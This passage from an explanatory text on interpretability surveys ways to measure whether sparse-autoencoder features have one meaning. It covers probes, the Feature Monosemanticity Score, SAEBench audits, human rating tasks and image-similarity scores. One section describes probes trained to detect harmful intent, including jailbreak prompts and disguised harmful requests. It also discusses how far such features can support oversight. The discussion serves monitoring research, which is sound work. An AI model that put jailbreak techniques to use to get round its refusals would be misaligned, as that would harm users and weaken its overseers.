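Comparing one feature with a label doesn't show how much information the other features carry about the same concept. Researchers measure this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the label from a network's activations or from its SAE features. Most probes use logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A *dense* probe can use every input, while a *k-sparse* probe is limited to k of them.

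### From one feature to several

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied k-sparse probes to the neurons of seven language models. They tested more than 100 properties of text, such as being in French or containing a particular compound word. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record every neuron's activation on texts that have the property and on texts that lack it.
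2. Choose k neurons, for instance those whose average activation differs most between the two groups.
3. Train a logistic regression on those k neurons and score it on new texts.
4. Repeat with other values of k and see how the score changes.

The second step is the hard one because a layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 170 billion sets of three, too many to try. Ranking neurons by their average difference is fast, but it scores each neuron alone, so it may select two nearly identical neurons and miss a weaker one that would add new information. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also used an optimization method that provably finds the best set from a shortlist.

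A one-feature probe can make a feature look purer than it is, because the probe sets its own threshold. Suppose a feature fires at strength 5 on deceptive texts and at strength 1 on all others. Its purity is very low if any activation above zero counts as firing, but a probe with a threshold of 3 classifies every text correctly.

### What a gap implies

Suppose the best single feature predicts a label with an accuracy of 0.70 and the best five together reach 0.95. The five features then contain information about the label that no single feature fully captures. This can happen in several ways, only some of which involve features with mixed meanings.

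- **The concept is a union of narrower ones.** Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. A probe for "athlete" needs several of them, though each may have a single meaning.
- **The concept is a combination of broader ones.** They also found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A probe for "living female soccer player" could combine those two with a neuron for soccer.
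- **The concept is in superposition.** Three neurons in one layer all respond to the phrase "social security", and each also responds to many unrelated phrases. Their sum separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked.

Looking at which neurons fire together helps to distinguish a union from superposition, because in a union of sport neurons, usually only one fires for a given athlete. It doesn't distinguish superposition from a combination, because all the neurons fire at once in both.

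Chanin and colleagues count split features in SAEs by adding features one at a time to a probe for a word's first letter. Each addition that raises F1 by more than 0.03 counts as another part of the split. Adding a second feature markedly improved the probe for L, revealing separate features for capital and lowercase L, but hardly changed the probe for N.

Equal scores for probes on one feature and on several are also ambiguous. If a dictionary contains two identical features for a concept, adding the second to a probe that already has the first doesn't change the score. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe can overlook redundant neurons for this reason. They mention removing the neurons already found and searching again as a remedy.

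### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) build that remedy into a single number, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). It draws on older measures of disentanglement, which test whether separate factors have separate features. They use a decision tree instead of logistic regression. A decision tree classifies texts through a series of tests, such as whether feature 12 is above 0.3. The first test uses the feature that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

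The first ingredient is a₀, the accuracy of that best feature alone. A feature that represents the concept well should have an a₀ near 1.

The second is the loss from removing the feature. Härle and colleagues delete it from the data, train a new tree, and record the accuracy a₁ of the best remaining feature:

local = 2 × (a₀ − a₁)

Accuracy can fall by at most 0.5, from 1 (perfect) to 0.5 (guessing), so doubling the fall gives a score from 0 to 1. If the best remaining feature is just as accurate, the local score is 0.

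The third is the gain from letting the first tree use more features. Let cᵢ be its accuracy after i steps of growth, and let n be the number of steps it takes to come close to perfect accuracy:

global = 1 − average of (cᵢ − a₀) over the n steps

If more features don't help, this is 1. The final score multiplies the single-feature accuracy by the average of the other two:

FMS = a₀ × (local + global) ÷ 2

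Härle and colleagues give the example of an existing SAE for Meta's language model Llama 3. The best feature had an accuracy of 0.75. Removing it lowered the accuracy by only 0.05, so the local score was 0.10. Adding features raised accuracy by 0.21 on average, so the global score was 0.79. The result is 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.33. They report 0.34, but rounding in the three inputs can explain the difference.

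Some hypothetical cases show what affects the score. In each, the test data are half positive and half negative, and no feature other than those described carries any information about the concept.

| Case | a₀ | local | global | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical perfect features | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One feature with a second meaning, which half of the negatives contain | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 |
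| The same feature, but no negatives contain the second meaning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No feature for the concept at all | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Two perfect copies score lower than one feature with two meanings. Both copies are monosemantic, and the score halves only because they are redundant. Removing the best two features together would bring the score back to 1. Härle and colleagues also report the score after removing the best five.

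Scores near 0.25 are hard to interpret because, as the last row shows, a concept entirely missing from the SAE also scores about 0.25. The global term can also be higher when a concept is spread over more features. If one extra feature raises the accuracy from 0.75 to 1, the term is 0.75. If the accuracy climbs evenly over 100 steps instead, the average gain is only about 0.13 and the term is 0.87. So the three ingredients are more informative than their product.

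### Training features on labels

Härle and colleagues also tried to raise the score by changing the training. Their guided SAE has a second term in its loss, which assigns one feature to each labelled concept and pushes that feature towards 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. They trained guided and ordinary SAEs on Llama 3 8B and tested them on toxic language, Shakespearean versus modern English, and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and telephone numbers.

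| Concept | SAE | a₀ | local | global | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | ordinary | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity | guided | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | ordinary | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | guided | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Privacy (average of 24) | ordinary | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Privacy (average of 24) | guided | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

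On average, it took 41 features from the ordinary SAE to match the accuracy of the guided SAE's single best feature. For each of the 26 concepts, the best feature in the guided SAE was the one assigned to that concept in training. The improvement was smallest for toxicity, which Härle and colleagues suggest may be several concepts, such as hate speech and profanity.

Guidance added a good detector without removing the concept from the other features. Halving the local scores gives the fall in accuracy when the guided feature is removed. The best remaining feature still has an accuracy of about 0.71 or 0.72 in all three cases, which is as good as the best feature of the ordinary SAE.

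The ordinary SAE in this comparison also has 2,048 of its 24,576 features active at once, far more than the 20 to 200 that *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, gives as typical. The FMS roughly doubled on average, but the practical gains were smaller. Härle and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the decoder directions to change its writing. Their success score, which averages the presence of the desired trait and the quality of the prose, rose from 0.95 to 0.98 for toxicity, 0.64 to 0.72 for style and 0.47 to 0.53 for privacy.

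### Negative examples decide which second meanings show

In the table of imaginary cases, the same two-meaning feature scored 0.56 or 1 depending on which texts without the concept were used. Every probe's score depends on these negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the data contain only people's names, some of them politicians', the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for anything political. If the negatives are random words instead, few will be names of other people, so a neuron for people in general will look like one for politicians.

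Their search for compound-word neurons used carefully chosen negatives. To find neurons for "social security", for example, they compared the phrase with other word pairs that contained either "social" or "security", and found many neurons that separated the two groups almost perfectly. On ordinary text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases, because the negatives had ruled out only neurons that respond to "social" or "security" alone.

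Random negatives have a different problem, which is that a second meaning that is rare among them hardly affects the average score. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but when Gurnee and colleagues counted its activations on raw text, fewer than half were on titles and the rest were on section headings.

For the same error rates, a feature's purity is lower when the concept is rarer. Suppose a feature fires on every deceptive text and on 1% of the others. On data that are half deceptive, its accuracy is 0.995. If only one text in 1,000 is deceptive, then in 100,000 texts it fires on 100 deceptive ones and 999 others, so its purity is about 9%.

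Hard negatives test only the alternatives a researcher has thought of, and random negatives mostly test common alternatives. Using both is better than using either alone, but Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have proved that any of their neurons has one meaning. Even for a neuron that seemed to detect French, they could not rule out a second meaning too rare to appear in their samples. The neuron also fired on French names in text written in other languages, which raises the question of what counts as French.

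### Do SAE features make better probes?

If SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should have an advantage when data are scarce or misleading, because it has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Two teams tested this in 2025.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from detecting basketball players to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For each text, they took the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B at the last token. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive text above a random negative one.

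Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task on validation data and recorded its test score, first with only the ordinary methods available and then with SAE probes added. Choosing without the test data avoided favouring SAEs by trying many probes and reporting the one that scored best by luck. With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement when the training set was reduced to as few as two examples or, separately, when one class was made as rare as 5%. In a direct comparison with up to half of the training labels wrong, SAE probes showed no advantage over logistic regression.

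Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also weigh all the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

They also tested the probes on eight tasks using data unlike the training data, and ordinary logistic regression generally held up better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations. The feature did not fire on the French phrase.

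In the second test, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for harmful intent in users' requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained a harmful request inside an innocent task, such as counting the request's words. A further 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises not in the training data.

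A dense probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data, but probes on about 20 features could. These probes did well on new prompts like those in the training data, but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

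Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. This suggests the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information, which no choice of features could recover.

The dense probe did have some help from the SAE. The researchers used features that differed greatly between the classes to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental clues before comparing the probes. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned to detect question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar flaws in their own data, though they could also find them with ordinary probes.

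### What poor accuracy says about meaning

The "living room" feature detects living rooms poorly, but it may well have one meaning, since it appears to represent the English phrase. Its low score on French shows that the label "living rooms" is wrong, but doesn't show that the feature mixes unrelated things.

Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for their result and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. The SAE may have learned the right concepts in distorted form, or missed some of them. It may also represent accidental clues as cleanly as the real ones, so that making a probe sparse would not favour the real ones. Only distortion would be evidence that the features themselves lack single meanings.

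The labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, though its AUC was only 0.76. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label for a quarter of them. On those sentences, the feature matched the majority verdict more often than the larger probes did.

High accuracy is also unreliable evidence of what a feature means. One feature separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. The dense probe's near-perfect score also doesn't show that the model has a single direction for harmful intent, because the probe may be adding up many related concepts.

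The failures are evidence against the hope that an overseer can search an SAE for the one feature that matches a dangerous concept and rely on it. For harmful intent, these SAEs contained no such feature. The DeepMind team cited this result, along with similar ones from other groups, when it moved away from basic research on SAEs.

### Auditing the benchmark

Many researchers use probes to compare whole SAEs. SAEBench includes several such tests, including k-sparse probing and two that measure how removing some features affects a probe.

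*Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. For example, a researcher trains it to tell doctors from nurses using biographies in which every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns gender as well as profession. The researcher then sets the SAE features most associated with gender to zero and measures how much more accurately the probe identifies profession. A large improvement should mean that a few features held most of the information about gender and little else.

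*Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several classes, such as professions. The researcher sets the features most important for one class to zero, then compares the drop in accuracy of that class's probe with the average drop for the other probes. If the nurse probe's accuracy falls by 0.35 and the others' falls by an average of 0.05, the difference is 0.30. Karvonen and colleagues designed both tests to give higher scores to SAEs that gather each concept into a few features and keep different concepts apart.

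*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked whether SAEBench's scores can be trusted to rank SAEs. Two of them, SCR and TPP, did badly.

The simplest check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. TPP with 50 features removed averaged 0.094, and Chanin calculated that two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. SCR scores varied less, and the threshold with ten features removed was 0.031. For one-feature probes, the threshold was 0.035 on SAEBench's original five datasets but 0.004 on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, which SAEBench added later.

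A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations and compared their scores with their true quality. True quality was measured by how closely the SAEs' decoder directions matched those of the invented concepts. For concepts the SAEs had room to learn, the rank correlation with true quality was 0.70 for one-feature probing and −0.03 for TPP with ten features removed. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten features removed and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores at the larger setting. Even with ten features removed, a perfect SAE built directly from the known concepts scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

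Chanin also tracked the scores while SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were training. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even with ten features removed.

The other scores passed more of these checks but were poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the variants better than chance, and four of those measure how well the SAE reconstructs its input. With one-feature probes on the original five datasets, a different variant scored highest in each of the three training runs.

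Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP, and rates probing on the 113 datasets as the most reliable test of those examined. The evidence for probing is also limited, because the artificial data gives every concept a direction by construction, and it is uncertain whether this holds in real models. With 16 features, nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 on single concepts they had room to learn, although their true quality varied widely. A benchmark score also averages over many tasks, so an overseer could not tell from even a reliable ranking of SAEs whether a particular feature has one meaning.

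### Measuring absorption

The audit left out SAEBench's absorption score because it detects one fault and is not meant to measure overall quality. Absorption occurs when a general feature stays off because a more specific one activates in its place, so this score is the test here most relevant to an overseer worried about silent failures.

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on the task of naming a word's first letter. For each letter, they trained a dense probe on the model's activations and used k-sparse probing to find the main SAE features. They then collected the words that the dense probe classified correctly but on which none of the main features fired. For each of these words, they estimated how much every active feature contributed to the model's answer. They counted the word as a case of absorption if the top contributing feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction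 (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and contributed much more than the next one. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words starting with that letter that the dense probe classified correctly.

This method probably undercounts, because it misses cases where the main feature still fires weakly and cases where several features contribute together. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will give its answer, so changing features at the original word has little effect.

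Karvonen and colleagues replaced the test of influence with a measurement of directions. Let p be the probe's direction, with length 1. A feature with strength aᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ contributes aᵢ(dᵢ · p) to the activation along p. Let M be the total contribution of the main features, and A the total from the other features that contribute positively. If the main features account for less of p than the original activation contains, then

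absorption = A ÷ (A + M)

If the main features contribute 0.6 and two others contribute 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.4. If the main features are off and others contribute everything, the score is 1. Words with no shortfall score 0. The final figure is the average score over all words the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench reports 1 minus this figure, so that higher is better.

The "short" feature shows why how strongly a feature fires matters as well as its direction. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the value for the main "starts with S" feature. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount.

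The newer score detects partial and shared absorption, but it may overcount. By default, any active feature with a positive contribution counts, however small the contribution. Directions in superposition overlap slightly by chance, so unrelated features can contribute a little. If the main features contribute 0.9 out of 1 and forty unrelated features contribute 0.005 each, the score is 0.18 even though there is no real absorption.

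Both versions showed more absorption in larger dictionaries. In SAEBench, the increase was only slight for the Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together. Both versions also depend on a dense probe that detects the concept better than the SAE does. Such a probe is easy to train for spelling, because anyone can label the first letters of a whole vocabulary without error. To measure how much of "deception" other features have absorbed, a researcher would first need an equally trustworthy probe for deception.

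## Judgements by people, and scores built to match them

Labels and probes require a researcher to name the concept first. A person looking through the texts or images that activate a feature can notice what they have in common, even if no dataset has a label for it. Bricken and colleagues could write a program to recognise Arabic script or DNA sequences, but most of their features were harder to define in code, such as one for text about fantasy games. For these features, they trusted human judgement more than any other measure they had.

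### Ratings on a rubric

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) reports a test in which one annotator rated 162 features and neurons from a small language model without knowing which were which. Many polysemantic neurons had seemed to have one meaning when a rater looked only at their strongest activations, so the examples came from 11 equal intervals covering the full range of activation. For each feature or neuron, the annotator formed a single interpretation from the whole range, then scored intervals against it, 412 in total.

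| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the next words that the feature makes likelier fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those words don't fit, whether the effect on them is clearly different in size | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth question doesn't apply to a feature with full marks on the third. The median for intervals of SAE features was 12. The median neuron scored 0, which means the annotator couldn't come up with any interpretation.

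Generous marking alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the scores are the opinion of one annotator, an author of the paper who had helped write the rubric, and no second rater checked them. The ratings also left out 460 of the 4,096 SAE features, which fired on fewer than one token in a million or not at all.

The rubric covers both when a feature fires and what it does to the output, so it combines two of the senses in which a feature can "mean one thing". A feature with no sensible effect on the output could in principle score 11, and Bricken and colleagues considered any feature scoring above 8 quite interpretable. A low rating is also ambiguous, because some features made no sense to the team at first but did after a closer look.

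Weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones, possibly because the SAE had learned a direction at a slight angle to the right one. A rater who saw only the strongest examples would have missed the poorer fit. Such a rater can at best measure purity, as Oikarinen and colleagues showed, and only for the strongest activations.

### Choosing between two images

Unlike a rating, the task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) has a right answer. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then had to pick which of two new photographs activates the unit more. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

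The study covered 767 units from nine vision models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. People were correct about 80% of the time when the reference images were photographs. They did worse in every model when the references were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. They did no better with larger models or models trained on more data. None of the newer models had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet (Inception v1).

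The 80% applies to an easy version of the task, in which one new photograph was among the most activating in ImageNet and the other was among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two models with the same reference images but slightly less extreme new photographs, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply even at this first step, and with synthetic reference images it was close to chance. People did not reliably predict the same units well in both versions.

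This could mean that the units respond to something else when they activate more weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate modes of behaviour and found that activations tailed off smoothly, with no second peak. That makes a sudden change of meaning less likely, but a second meaning could be spread through the same range. The task would also become harder for a unit with one meaning if its response varied by degree, because the two photographs would differ less.

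A high score doesn't show that a unit has one meaning either, because the task measures whether people can predict a unit's responses, and they can do that for a unit with two familiar meanings. The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts can score 100% if both appear among its nine strongest images, since a participant will then correctly pick either one when it appears in a new pair.

### Finding the intruder

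Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a different task for text. It comes from research on topic models, where people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a list. For each SAE feature, the judge sees five short passages and has to find the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test can cover weak activations as well as strong ones. Markers highlight the activating tokens in those four passages and random tokens in the intruder. A judge who guesses at random would be right 20% of the time.

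The method doesn't require a written description, so a bad description can't cause a bad score. Paulo and Belrose also reject the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that can be put into a few words. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell intuitively which examples belong to it.

They did the task themselves for 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. On average they found the intruder 65% of the time, rising to 78% for the strongest activations. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

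Language models largely agreed with the human judges about which features were easy. Human scores had a correlation of 0.84 (0.85 by rank) with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.83 for three other models and 0.64 for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. People mostly scored higher than the models, which suggests that the models weren't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

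The agreement between people is less certain. Two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 across 40 features, but they saw only three to five sets of passages for each feature. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. Even in the main comparison, people saw only 10 to 20 sets per feature, so a feature's score could easily be off by 10 percentage points. The human judges were also the paper's authors, so the results measure how well specialists agree with language models and may not hold for people in general.

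The intruder test is stricter than choosing between two images, but it still lets some features with two meanings pass. Suppose half of the passages that activate a feature are about cats and half about cars, and the intruder is about neither. A sensible judge picks the passage that has no partner. If the four activating passages are all on one subject (probability 1/8) or split two and two (3/8), only the intruder stands alone. If they split three and one (1/2), two passages stand alone and the judge has to guess between them. The expected score is

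1/8 + 3/8 + ½ × 1/2 = 75%

If only a tenth of the passages are about cars, the expected score rises to 85%. Both scores are above the human average of 65% on real features, so a feature can score well on this test and still have a second meaning, especially a rare one.

Paulo and Belrose also ran a version that tests whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. All five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the activation range. If the feature only marked a concept as present or absent, strong and weak examples would look alike and the judge could only guess. With four of the strongest examples and one of the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. With four of the weakest and one of the strongest, it was right only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing.

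They conclude that most of these features aren't both monosemantic and simply on or off. A feature for anger that fired more strongly on angrier text would also fail this test, despite having one meaning. But then one very angry passage among four mild ones should stand out as much as one mild passage among four very angry ones. In the results, a strong example among weak ones stood out less than a weak one among strong ones. This difference fits better with features whose strong examples share a theme and whose weak examples are more mixed.

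### Themes that change with the dataset

All of these methods rely on people recognising a theme, and people can find themes that have little to do with the feature. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, fed sentences from several datasets to BERT, a language model from Google, and looked at those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. In those from novels, characters were pulling documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of cases and pockets. Anyone who had used only one of the datasets would have confidently reached a clear but wrong interpretation.

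To see how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained a neuron's strongest sentences, the strongest sentences for a random direction in BERT's activations, or sentences drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
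| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

At least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the random sets. The definition was loose, since any property shared by three of the ten sentences counted as a pattern, even length. Requiring both annotators to agree removes most of these false positives.

Agreement doesn't distinguish the neurons from the random directions, which did as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the far end differ from one dataset to the next. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. These patterns were real properties of the regions rather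 than of the neuron.

The problem may be less severe for SAE features. A neuron in BERT's last layer has some value for every sentence, so its top ten sentences are only the highest in a continuous range. An SAE feature is off most of the time, so a rater can sample from all the text that turns it on. As a control, Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of their language model with its weights shuffled. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, but the team couldn't find convincing interpretations for the others. So their interpretations of the original model's features were not just themes that a person could find in any network. Those interpretations still came from a single collection of text, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several.

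### The MonoSemanticity score

Human judgement is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) kept their two-image task but replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar images are. This allowed tests of any direction in a network's activations, whereas the human data covered only single neurons.

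Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, did without the task and measured the similarity directly. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

MS = sum of (aₙ × aₘ × sₙₘ) ÷ sum of (aₙ × aₘ)

Both sums run over all pairs of different images n and m. The activation aₙ is rescaled so that the feature's weakest activation in the dataset is 0 and its strongest is 1. The similarity sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a separate network, an image encoder, produces for the two images. Pach and colleagues mainly used the encoder DINOv2.

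Suppose a feature fires on three images, two of parrots and one of a ruler. Its activation is 0 on all the others, so they don't count.

| Pair | Activations | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1, parrot 2 | 1 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Parrot 1, ruler | 1 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Parrot 2, ruler | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 1.70 | | 0.81 |

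The score is 0.81 ÷ 1.70 ≈ 0.48. If the ruler activated the feature at only 0.1, the score would be 0.75. So weak activations count toward the score, but a second meaning that appears only at low strength barely lowers it.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by showing people two grids of images, each containing the 16 that most strongly activate one neuron or SAE feature. They asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The study had 71 participants and 1,000 pairs of grids. Each pair received three answers, and the majority decided. People chose the grid with the higher score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, only slightly above chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

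The overall figure depends on the mix of pairs, which the researchers balanced so that large differences were about as common as small ones. Two random features from one of these SAEs would differ by only about 0.2 on average, and people agreed with the score about 70% of the time for pairs with that difference. The score is therefore better at separating very coherent features from incoherent ones than at ranking ordinary features. People never saw the weaker activations, so the study tested only part of what the score measures. The question was also mostly about similarity, so the answers show that the encoder and people judge similarity alike, not that they agree on whether a feature has one meaning.

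Similarity is least reliable as a measure of whether a feature has one meaning when the concept is broad. A feature for animals has one meaning, but its images range from beetles to whales, so it could score no higher than a feature that mixes two narrow concepts. Splitting a broad feature into narrower ones will usually raise the score. In the largest SAEs, the best features reached 1.00, which requires images with almost identical vectors. A feature that fired only on two copies of the same photograph would score 1.00. A high score also doesn't guarantee a precise effect. Pach and colleagues mention a feature for golden retrievers that could make a model write about any dog when they raised the feature's activation.

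In the last layer of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Pach and colleagues report an average score of 0.01 for the original neurons and up to 0.23 for SAE features. Even the best neuron scored only 0.01, so the score hardly distinguishes one neuron from another. The rescaling is a likely reason. A neuron has some value for every image, so after rescaling most images carry substantial weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of any two images in the dataset. The comparison shows that SAE features pick out more coherent sets of images, but it gives little evidence about whether a neuron's strongest images share a theme.

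### A score without an outside encoder

When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a version of CLIP as the encoder, the average score for the same neurons rose from 0.01 to 0.48, and the best average for SAE features rose from 0.23 to about 0.62. The scores still agreed with people's judgements about equally well, so changing the encoder preserved much of the ranking.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trace this to anisotropy. Some encoders place all their vectors in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images look similar. They measured the average cosine similarity between images as 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2, another image-and-text model, and 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. MonoSemanticity scores computed with these encoders followed the same order, whichever model's features were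 scored. A researcher who compares features from two models, using each model as its own encoder, may therefore find a difference that comes only from the encoders.

Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, compares images by the SAE features they activate. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people judge similarity by weighing the features two things share against those that only one of them has. To score an SAE feature, Filus and Pokuciński take up to 1,000 pairs of images that both activate it. They measure the overlap between each pair's sets of active features by IoU and average the results.

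A feature counts as active when its activation is above its average in the training data. If one image activates "wings", "beak" and "feathers" and another activates "wings", "beak" and "branch", they share two features out of four, so the overlap is 0.5. A feature for wings should score well because images of birds activate the same other features each time. A feature that responds to both birds and rulers should have less overlap.

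For SAEs trained on DINOv3, where anisotropy is low, the two scores ranked features similarly, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński then tested which score better predicts the effect of removing features. They trained probes to recognise 100 kinds of object from SAE features, deleted the features that mattered most for one kind, and measured how much accuracy fell. With four features deleted, the correlation between an SAE's average score and the drop in accuracy was as follows.

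| Model | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The new score had an advantage only for CLIP, the most anisotropic of the three. These correlations are across whole SAEs, so they don't show that a high-scoring feature is a better target than a low-scoring one in the same SAE.

Sparsity may explain part of the result. The feature being scored is always active on both images, so the overlap can't be zero. If each image has ten active features and they share only that one, the overlap is 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active features each, it is 1/127, or less than 0.01. One of the researchers' SAEs had an average score of 0.084. A sparser SAE therefore has a higher minimum score, whatever its features mean. Sparser SAEs also tended to lose more accuracy when the researchers deleted a few features.

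Without the outside encoder, the score also depends on the rest of the SAE and on which things tend to appear together in the images. A feature for the colour red has one meaning, but it fires on cars, flowers and flags, which share few other features. A feature that responds to both forks and plates has two meanings, but its overlap could be high because forks and plates appear in the same kitchens and restaurants. Filus and Pokuciński recommend the score mainly for natural photographs, where objects tend to appear in their usual surroundings. They did not test it against human judgements.

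## Explanations written and scored by language models

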